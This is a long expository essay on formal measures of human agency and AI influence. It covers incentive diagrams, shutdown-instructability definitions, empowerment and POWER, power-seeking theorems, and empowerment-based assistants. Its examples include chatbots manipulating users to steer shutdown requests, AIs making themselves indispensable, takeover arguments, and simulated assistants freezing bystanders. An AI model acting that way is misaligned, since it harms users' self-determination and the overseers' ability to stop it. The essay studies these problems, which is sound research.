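Treating people as agents also weakens the path test, which Everitt and colleagues proved for one agent making one decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways to extend the test. One is to hold everyone else's policy fixed, which in effect turns the other people back into chance variables. The other is to treat a series of decisions as a single choice of policy, but this works only if one agent makes them all.

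The test can miss real incentives when several agents adapt to one another. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its scores. The diagram has no path from the actor's decision through the state of the world to the actor's utility. Yet the actor behaves as if it wanted to control the world, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that earn rewards. Similarly, an assistant that sought only a reviewer's approval might learn to pressure customers if the reviewer had learned to approve of whatever sold well.

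Whether people are represented as variables or as agents also matters in newer applications. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts, and revises the diagram as it learns more. It enters its available actions as decisions, its objectives as utilities and external factors as chance variables. An outside checker can then inspect the diagram. But the people whom the task affects are external factors, so by default the model represents them as things to be steered. The check also depends on how accurately the model describes its own objectives.

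*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to study the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. This matters for self-determination because people can't make an informed choice about a system that hides relevant facts from them.

### Protecting the ability to say stop

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use these diagrams to define what it would take for a person to stay in control of an AI system. In their diagram, the system first makes a decision that may affect whether the person asks it to shut down. It then decides how to respond, and either shuts down, along with any other systems it has created, or carries on. The last variable is the person's utility, where zero is neutral.

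Carey and Everitt model the person's request as a chance variable. They do so because they are analysing the AI's decisions, and it lets them allow for people who behave irrationally. But the person's utility is in the diagram, so the model can show whether the outcome is good for them. The main definitions are:

- **Vigilance.** The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect to be worse off if the system continues. They may also ask when there is no need.
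- **Obedience.** If the person asks for shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, even in situations that would never normally arise.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero.
- **Shutdown instructability.** The system is obedient and cautious, and it behaves in a way that ensures the person is vigilant.
- **Non-obstruction.** Suppose the person had different values and behaved accordingly. For every such change in a given set, they would do at least as well with the system as they would if it shut down.

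Shutdown instructability guarantees that the person's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person tells the system to stop, and an obedient system does. The person therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, the system could make itself so indispensable, for example by controlling the person's heating, bank account and medicines, that the person might rightly decide never to switch it off.

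Non-obstruction comes closer to self-determination, because it protects people whose values turn out to be different. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot whose designers trained it to keep users talking. The chatbot could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It would then shut down exactly when the user would want it to. Carey and Everitt call such a system *shutdown aligned*, and if it is also cautious, the user's expected utility is again at least zero. But a user who valued being obeyed would get −1 from this chatbot and zero from shutting it down, so the chatbot is obstructive.

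They also prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. This is a good reason to want AI systems that follow instructions, even if those systems could work out what people want without asking. The result doesn't require caution, though, so a non-obstructive system may still make itself indispensable.

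All these conditions still allow some influence on people's preferences. A system that is shutdown instructable can't use threats or deception to avoid being shut down, but it can change a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A shutdown instructable system could even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

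Non-obstruction doesn't solve this problem because it concerns what would happen if a person's values were different, not whether the AI changed them. Suppose a chatbot gradually makes a lonely man prefer it to his friends. If the modeller measures the man's utility by his new preferences, the chatbot might meet every condition on the list.

The definitions are also hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an AI to maximise it. In practice, they would have to approximate vigilance and caution, for example by favouring actions with small or reversible effects and by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan.

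Removing the incentive to influence the shutdown request, as the news app's redesign did for opinions, isn't enough here. A system that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to lie about its plans or to explain them. A person may then let it continue when they would have stopped it had they known what it was doing.

### Do acyclic diagrams leave human intentions without causes?

Causal influence diagrams are *acyclic*, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that this makes them the wrong model of people. The paper depicts standard alignment research as a diagram in which a human judges what the AI does, and no arrow leads into that judgement. Mitelut and colleagues compare this to mind–body dualism, because intentions seem to appear from outside the physical world. But childhood poverty, culture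 and politics shape what people want. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to support the opposing party's position if they wrongly believed that their own party had backed it. The paper recommends diagrams with loops, in which people and AI systems shape each other.

The objection applies to any diagram that omits these influences, but a diagram can include them without containing loops. The news app's diagram already has an arrow from the story to the reader's opinions, and a modeller can add arrows from the reader's upbringing and friends. Giving each variable a date removes the loops. Monday's story changes Monday evening's opinions, which affect Tuesday's clicks, which affect Wednesday's story. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) does this in its diagrams, with a new copy of each variable at every time step. It also adds a variable for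 outside events, because the system's records don't include everything that affects its users.

Dating the variables also shows how far ahead a system has reason to plan. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that a recommender maximising the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence users' future states, since this can make later rewards easier to get. If the app's choices on Monday were rewarded only for Monday's clicks, no path from those choices to the reward would run through readers' opinions on Tuesday. This is another way to remove the incentive, but it also removes any reason to help readers with something that takes a week.

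Kenton and colleagues allow loops, but only between the rules that govern the variables. For example, the app's exaggeration may make readers more sceptical, and their scepticism may lead the app to exaggerate more. The readers' policy and the app's policy then depend on each other, but each occasion still has a first and a last event.

Part of the objection still holds. In Carey and Everitt's example, the chatbot's manipulation distorts what the user asks for but leaves their underlying values alone, whereas a real chatbot might change both. Everitt and colleagues also admit that causal diagrams work poorly when the causal relationships themselves change. For example, as a girl grows up, her friends' opinions may start to influence her more than her parents' do. A modeller can draw a separate diagram for each year, but would need to know in advance when the influence shifts.

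### From an incentive to actual influence

A system may have an incentive and never act on it, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out. The news app might be too simple to learn that angry stories lead to more clicks later, or its designers might not have trained it for long enough. The path test also gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't distinguish an app that would gain one click in a million by changing opinions from one whose whole business depends on changing them.

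To measure how much a system influences people, researchers need data about them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under an undeployed recommender. They then penalised recommenders for causing changes outside a range of "safe shifts", which can be based on how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. The method worked in simulations, where the researchers knew the users' true preferences. Researchers can't observe real people's preferences directly, and it may be hard to say how those preferences would have developed without any recommender.

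The test ignores side effects, such as the reader's lost sleep, so it can also miss harmful influence. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore defines *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not this increases its utility. This concept is often more relevant to protecting people, because an accidental change to someone's opinions affects them as much as an intended one. But designers can't remove all impact from a product meant to inform or advise.

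An incentive to influence people also doesn't show that the influence would be wrong. The lecturer has an incentive to raise attendance, and a doctor whose clinic gets a bonus for healthy patients has an incentive to change how patients feel about smoking. Their diagrams have the same form as the news app's. The lecturer, the doctor and the app differ in how they influence people and in whether those people would accept the change.

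*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes judging such cases by what people want their preferences to be, an idea similar to Frankfurt's second-order desires. For example, a smoker may want to lose the desire to smoke, but few readers want an app to make them angrier. This seems a better standard than requiring that preferences stay unchanged, because it allows people to seek out influences they value.

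However, an AI system could also change these higher preferences. A modeller can add them to the diagram and apply the path test to them. If a company asked users whether they liked how the app had changed them, and rewarded the app whenever they said yes, their higher preferences would be on the path too.

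## Computing empowerment, for an AI and for the person it assists

An app rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences has an incentive to change them. Designers could instead reward it for what people are able to bring about, whatever they want. *Empowerment* measures that ability without specifying a goal. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents that have no task. Such an agent should keep its options open, as the title of one of their papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, suggests.

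The empowerment of a state s is the channel capacity from the agent's next n actions to the state in which it ends up:

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s) = max [ H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ, s) ]

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. The first term is high when many end states are likely. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. Subtracting it excludes variety the agent didn't cause. If a lift takes its passenger to one of eight floors at random, whichever button they press, both terms are 3 bits and the passenger's empowerment is zero.

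### A corridor, a locked room and a bad joystick

When nothing happens by chance, the second term disappears and empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent in a corridor of seven squares might be able to step left, step right or stay. With n = 3, it has 27 possible sequences of moves. From the middle, these lead to all seven squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. From either end, they lead to only four, so its empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that maximized only empowerment would therefore move to the middle and stay there.

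An agent that maximizes empowerment would also tend to balance a pendulum, without being told that upright is good. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows that empowerment is highest when the pendulum stands upright.

With n = 10, a woman in a locked room of four squares can reach any of them, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If she has a key, and another twelve squares lie within reach outside, she has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The key adds to her empowerment even if she chooses to stay, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues note in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). But the horizon n must be long enough for her to use it. With n = 1, the key would add nothing unless she was already at the door. The formula gives no guidance on how long the horizon should be, so someone has to choose it.

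Empowerment is harder to compute when controls are unreliable. Suppose a man's wheelchair moves only half the time when he pushes the joystick, and never moves when he doesn't. If he pushed on half of all occasions, the chair would move a quarter of the time, and the uncertainty about whether it moves would be 0.81 bits. Knowing whether he pushed would lower that to 0.5 bits, a reduction of 0.31. If he pushed on 40 per cent of occasions, the uncertainty would fall from 0.72 to 0.40 bits, a reduction of 0.32. No other frequency gives a larger reduction, so his empowerment is 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a joystick that always works.

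The pattern is used only to score the chair, and nobody would really steer that way. A standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds the best pattern in small cases, but the number of action sequences soon becomes too large. Three possible moves at each of twenty steps already give about 3.5 billion sequences.

The original definition also requires the agent to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, but people adjust their actions as they go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and which counts the whole route as well as its end. This version never gives a lower value than the original.

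### Averaging over goals instead

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a rival measure for AI agents, which they write POWER. It brings goals back in, but as a crowd. Imagine giving the agent a reward function at random, letting it do as well as it possibly can, and averaging the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

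If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With n such states, a very patient agent averages n / (n + 1). By this formula, the woman in the locked room would have a POWER of 0.80 without the key and 0.94 with it.

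In the corridor, a very patient agent can always walk to the best square and stay there, so its POWER is close to ⅞ wherever it stands. Three-step empowerment is much lower at the ends than in the middle. Both measures are valid, but empowerment over a few steps suits short-term questions, such as what a burglar can do in the next minute, while a patient agent's POWER suits long-term ones, such as pension planning.

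Turner and colleagues also found cases in which empowerment is the same but POWER differs. Suppose a traveller picks one of two cafés for lunch and then one of two hotels. In one town each café is near only one of the hotels, and in another both hotels are within reach of both cafés. The traveller has 1 bit of empowerment over lunch and 1 bit over where to sleep in both towns, but POWER is higher in the second because only there can they always combine the better café with the better hotel. Turner and colleagues say that empowerment could be fixed by counting routes instead of end states, as the version used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues does. That version would give the traveller 2 bits in the second town.

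Both measures count outcomes that an agent could reach but doesn't know how to reach, a fault that matters more for people than for simple programs. Some set of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that averages over the best policies the agent knows. In their example there are five final states, two of them very hard to find. With random rewards between 0 and 1, as before, an agent that acts at random would score ½, one that can find three of the states ¾, and one that can find all five ⅚. The environment is the same in each case, and the agent gains power by learning, as a person does after moving to a foreign country.

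### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Suppose a robot can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. The three final states have rewards of 0, 1 and 5 in some order. Shutdown has the reward of 5 in two of the six possible orders, so an optimal robot goes right in the other four.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues generalises this count. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, then each arrangement of rewards that favours the smaller side can be paired with one that favours the larger side by swapping rewards. So whatever rewards one starts with, at least half of their arrangements favour keeping more options or leave the agent indifferent. Shutdown usually leaves the agent with one option for ever, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

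In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli later raised the share to three-quarters in a similar toy example. The share can be much higher when there are many more options. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The action leading to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, either. In one of their small environments, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and another to a state with ⅔, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

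The more serious doubt is whether the arrangements should be counted as equally likely. Engineers who want a robot to shut down when told will try to pick one of the two arrangements that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but answer that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. They may well be right, but that is a claim about training, which the theorem does not cover. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls the assumed distribution the known weak point of such theorems and sets out conditions for a power measure that avoids this weakness.

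Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that our ignorance of an AI's goals justifies three assumptions: no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent cares about something. Under these assumptions, if one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as having more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

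Real choices rarely look like that, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of positions and always predict which one an unknown agent will prefer. Two positions with the same four possible outcomes illustrate the proof. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the rest at ⅙ each.

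An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that wants only one outcome gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second, so it chooses the second. Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. It is 0.42 bits for the first position and 0.21 for the second, so it ranks the two positions wrongly for every agent that wants only one outcome.

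The limit matters less when an AI could gain near-absolute power, since that would make almost any goal easier to achieve. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI goals are random, and he leaves open that they may be benign. His result somewhat supports the worry about a single AI with a good chance of taking over, but it gives little guidance about AI systems in a world with many other agents, where pursuing power is risky and takes resources.

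Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim that strong.

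As evidence that capable systems may weigh other values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model can recognise the right answer in a chat and still cut corners when it pursues a goal over many steps. But he is right in his main point that the usefulness of power for most goals doesn't show how much harm an agent would do to get it.

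An evaluator can still use POWER to measure how much an AI could achieve from its present position, with the passwords and budget it has, without predicting that it will try to get more.

### From a motive to a form of help

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani applied the measure to people. They proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Their robot would maintain three quantities that roughly match the laws: the human's empowerment, the human's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. An injury usually takes away things a person can do, so the robot could avoid causing one without a definition of harm.

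Game designers had already tried something similar with computer-controlled characters. Turner and colleagues point out that characters that maximise a player's empowerment become helpful, while those that minimise it become enemies.

Du and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test the idea with real users. They wanted an assistant that could help without guessing what the person was after. If boxes block a hallway, it should clear a path and let the person walk, instead of carrying them to wherever it thinks they are going. They added a term to the assistant's usual reward:

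R = R_original + c · E_human

where c sets how much the person's empowerment matters. This doesn't amount to opening every door. In their example with four doors, one is too narrow for the person and another leads to a place they can already reach through a third, so opening either would add nothing.

In the first test, a simulated person in a small grid was hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with different goals and compared their assistant with ones that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

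| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
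| Maximises a quick substitute for empowerment | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

An assistant that inferred the person's goal sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which told the assistant nothing new, so both were stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. Maximising empowerment was more reliable but led to longer routes, and goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and correct.

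Computing empowerment takes too long to do during a game, so the quick substitute simulates random actions and measures the variance of where they end up. Du and colleagues used it to help people land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often. However, the substitute drops the second term of the formula, so it works only if the effect of chance is small and the same everywhere. For example, it would wrongly give the passenger in the random lift a very high score.

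### Counting what people do instead of what they could do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to larger problems in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They trained neural networks to tell which later states followed a given action and which came from somewhere else. A network that can do this has in effect learned how much more likely the action made each later state, and mutual information is an average of this quantity. The resulting assistant beat earlier methods in harder versions of the block-moving task and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together in a cramped kitchen.

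A modified quantity, *effective empowerment*, makes this possible. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's actual policy, summed over time with a discount. It is much easier to estimate than the original because it doesn't require a maximum over possible patterns of action, only data on what people do.

I think effective empowerment is a worse measure than empowerment when applied to people. An honest building inspector always gives the correct verdict. She could pass or fail any building, so her empowerment over the verdict is 1 bit. But her effective empowerment is zero, because once we know the state of the building, we know what she will do. A colleague who decided by tossing a coin would have an effective empowerment of 1 bit. Effective empowerment therefore has the same defect as treating unpredictability as agency.

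Effective empowerment also reintroduces the problem of influence. Ordinary empowerment doesn't depend on what the person wants, so an assistant can't raise it by changing their mind. Effective empowerment depends on how the person behaves, so an assistant that can affect their habits might increase its own reward by, for example, making a settled person restless.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If a person usually chooses actions that earn more reward, could eventually reach any state and cares enough about the distant future, then higher effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. But that average is over goals spread evenly across all states. Critics reject this kind of assumption for POWER, and it is no more plausible for people, since very few would be equally happy in every state.

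### Assistants built on language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to a coding assistant that suggests how to continue a half-written program. Programmers often find that such tools start well and then run on, making decisions that the programmer wanted to make. The method, called Empower, trains the assistant to stop in time:

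1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each next piece of text is, given what comes before.
3. Multiply the probabilities together, and keep going for as long as the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point and then stop.

If the next five pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, their product is 0.83 after four and 0.33 after five. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer. The reasoning is that typing predictable text gives a person little influence over the program, so the assistant should type it for them and stop when they have a real choice to make.

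In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With the smallest of three assistants, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to work on a problem with two assistants, without telling them which was which. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

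| | Empower | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked the quieter assistant, Empower, but it is less clear that empowerment was the reason. Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the study didn't include an equally brief assistant that wasn't based on empowerment. In the simulations, limiting suggestions to ten tokens came close to Empower's acceptance rate with two of the three assistants, though it solved fewer problems. The study with people also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, equal to a probability of about 6 per cent, so many of the suggestions can't have been very obvious. A language model also wrote the training programs, which were supposed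 to be the human's own work.

Still, the result is useful to designers because the assistant left more of the decisions to users without requiring them to rate answers or explain what they were trying to write. The experiment does not show whether the assistant would do so in ordinary software or over months of use.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured effective empowerment in language-model agents. Ellis and colleagues report that it correlated with the agents' performance on web tasks. So within a year researchers were using the same quantity both to train assistants that leave choices to people and to estimate how capable AI agents are.

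A newer proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), abandons channel capacity because a number of bits has no clear meaning in terms of a person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap between channel capacity and usefulness for those goals can be arbitrarily large, and that an assistant can prefer controls that are useless for every goal the person might have.

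### When somebody else is in the room

All these assistants serve one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander and measured what happened to them. On a grid of 25 squares, the user and the bystander each walk towards goals that keep moving, with boxes in their way. The assistant can move the boxes and, in one version, freeze the bystander for three steps. It earns reward only for helping the user, either by raising the user's effective empowerment or by working out the user's goal.

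They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
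| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures near 50 per cent need careful interpretation, because the definition counts any loss, however small, and an assistant that affected the bystander at random would also lower their score in about half the layouts. The differences between the two columns are better evidence, because both columns use the same layouts. These differences are large only in the last two rows, where the assistant can do the most.

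When given the power to freeze the bystander, an assistant that was sure of the user's goal used it whenever the bystander moved while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander as a nuisance. The other kind of assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random. This estimate already allowed for the bystander getting in the way, so the assistant had less reason to freeze them. This restraint is an accidental benefit of a crude assumption, and a better model of the bystander might remove it.

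The rest of the harm had more ordinary causes. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stopped on top of the goal. Another made a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third case, the bystander began the run boxed into a corner, and the assistant left them there because letting them out did not help the user.

Whether that last case counts as harm depends on the comparison. Yang and colleagues compared the assistant with one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as harmful. It wouldn't if they had compared it with an assistant that did nothing. I think their choice is defensible for an assistant that could easily have helped, but a regulator who wants to know whether a product makes bystanders worse off should compare it with no product.

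The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on another 110 layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The joint version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

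Weighting everyone's empowerment equally is also a choice, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. If a hospital robot helps a nurse and gets in the way of a patient, it is strange to count a bit of empowerment the same for both. With twenty bystanders, the user would get one twenty-first of the total weight, and the assistant would need to know what all twenty bystanders could do.

### A warning sign in an AI, a target for a person

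The formula for empowerment is the same for an AI and for a person, so our reason for judging a high score differently in each case must come from outside the formula.

We judge high empowerment differently in a person and in an AI mostly because of what we believe about their goals. A wide range of options is good for a person because they can choose according to their own values and change their mind later. In an AI whose goals nobody can check, the same range means that a mistake in those goals could do more damage and be harder to reverse. Both judgements have exceptions. If people could verify an AI's goals and stop it at any time, a high score would mostly mean that it was good at its job. High empowerment can also be bad in a person, as it is in a dictator.

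Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent, and say that theirs poses no such risk because it empowers the human. This seems right for a program that completes lines of code, but the distinction is less reliable for a more capable assistant. A robot can open more doors for its user if it has more keys, and it can't open any if it has been switched off. A good planner trying to maximise a person's empowerment might therefore gather resources to do it.

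Both scores can rise together, as an example from Tarsney shows. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so timid that they would go along with any topping anyone suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power needn't be a fixed quantity that one party takes from another, though it is at least partly fixed when people want different things and won't give way.

An example with a lamp shows the same point in bits. A woman switches the lamp on or off, and then an AI system may change it. If the AI always leaves the lamp as she set it, she has 1 bit of empowerment, because her choice determines whether the lamp ends up on or off. The AI also has 1 bit, because it could overrule her. If the AI started to choose the setting itself, her empowerment would drop to zero and the AI's would stay at 1 bit.

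A person's empowerment depends on the policies of everyone around them, and researchers normally compute it assuming the AI keeps behaving as it does now. An AI could therefore acquire the means to overrule people in one area after another while their measured empowerment stayed high or even rose, with no warning in the score before the AI began to overrule them.

It helps to compute the person's score a second time, with the AI following whatever policy is worst for them. For the shared lamp, the woman's two scores are 1 and 0, because she has control only if the AI allows it. If she and the AI each had a lamp that only they could switch, both of her scores would be 1 and the AI would still have its own bit. In that case, her empowerment and the AI's can safely rise together.

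## Counting the goals a person can reach instead of the influence they have

If a woman is the only person who can switch a lamp on or off, the lamp gives her 1 bit of empowerment, even if she has no use for it. In the 1990s, economists argued over whether a measure of freedom of choice should also count options the person has no use for.

### Does every option count?

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one set of options offers more freedom than another. They proposed three conditions:

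- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option they share.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions simply counts the options, even though each condition sounds harmless. The first condition implies that someone who can only be a teacher has as much freedom as someone who can only be a carpenter. If both can also work on a ferry, the third condition implies that they are still equally free. So swapping one option for another never changes a person's freedom, and any two sets of the same size are equal. The second and third conditions together imply that every extra option adds freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". When nothing happens by chance, empowerment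 gives the same ranking, because it is then the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach.

In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, the economist Amartya Sen argues that the options must matter to the person. If we only count options, somebody with three jobs they would hate has more freedom than somebody with two they would love.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) shows that the counting result depends mainly on the first condition, which says that any two people with only one option each are equally free. Even if we weaken the other two conditions so that an extra option may add nothing, every remaining ranking still counts options, up to some limit. Anyone who rejects counting therefore has to deny that a person whose only option is a job they love is exactly as free as a person whose only option is a job they hate.

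In an earlier lecture, *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) described freedom as the actual ability to achieve things one values, such as being well nourished or moving about. Two people with identical bicycles may not be equally able to get around if one of them is disabled. Combining several such abilities into one number requires weighing them against each other, and Sen saw no way to do that without a value judgement.

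Using the person's own preferences creates different problems. The simplest method is to score a set of options by the best one in it. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this method, closing every other career to her would leave her score unchanged. The score would also depend on what she wants now. Sen pointed out that a disabled person may become content through resignation, and their contentment then hides what they can't do. An AI assistant could raise such a score by persuading people to want less.

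A compromise is to consider several sets of preferences a person might have. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count an option only if removing it would reduce freedom, for example because it is the best one from some point of view. To compare two sets of options, they combine the sets and see which one contributed more options that count. This method can rank sets in a cycle. Suppose a car is better than any bus from every point of view, but people disagree about everything else. Three buses then beat two boats by three to two, and two boats beat the car by two to one. But the car beats three buses by one to zero, because nobody who had the car would take a bus.

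Foster shows that the result can depend entirely on which preferences we treat as possible. If we allow only one preference ordering, only the best option matters, while allowing every conceivable ordering can lead us back to counting options.

### From capability to individual power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take up Sen's approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, but use possible goals instead of possible preferences. They define a goal as a set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which Jill is an engineer. A person's *capability* for a goal is the probability, discounted for delay, that they would attain it if they pursued it. For a state s and a goal g,

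- C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if g doesn't hold and nothing more can happen;
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1.

The man whose wheelchair moves only half the time when he pushes the joystick wants to reach a window one move away. With γ = 0.9 and one try left, his capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two tries left, he either gets there on the first or still has the second, so his capability is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 0.65.

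The average in the last line depends on a model of how the person would behave if they had the goal, including their mistakes. Being able to win the lottery therefore raises a person's empowerment and POWER, but not their capability.

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of capability from six axioms, one of which is that capability is zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. The axioms leave some freedom in the formula, and they openly choose the simplest version for practical reasons. They then combine the capabilities into *individual power*:

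I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on a list, whichever of them the person holds. The exponent ζ (zeta) and the logarithm follow from further axioms, of which these are the most important:

- Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
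- If a person's life has two independent parts, their power is the sum of their power in each.

Someone who is certain to reach any of eight goals has 3 bits, like the passenger in the eight-button lift. The third axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. With ζ = 2, someone certain to reach either of two goals has 1 bit, while someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

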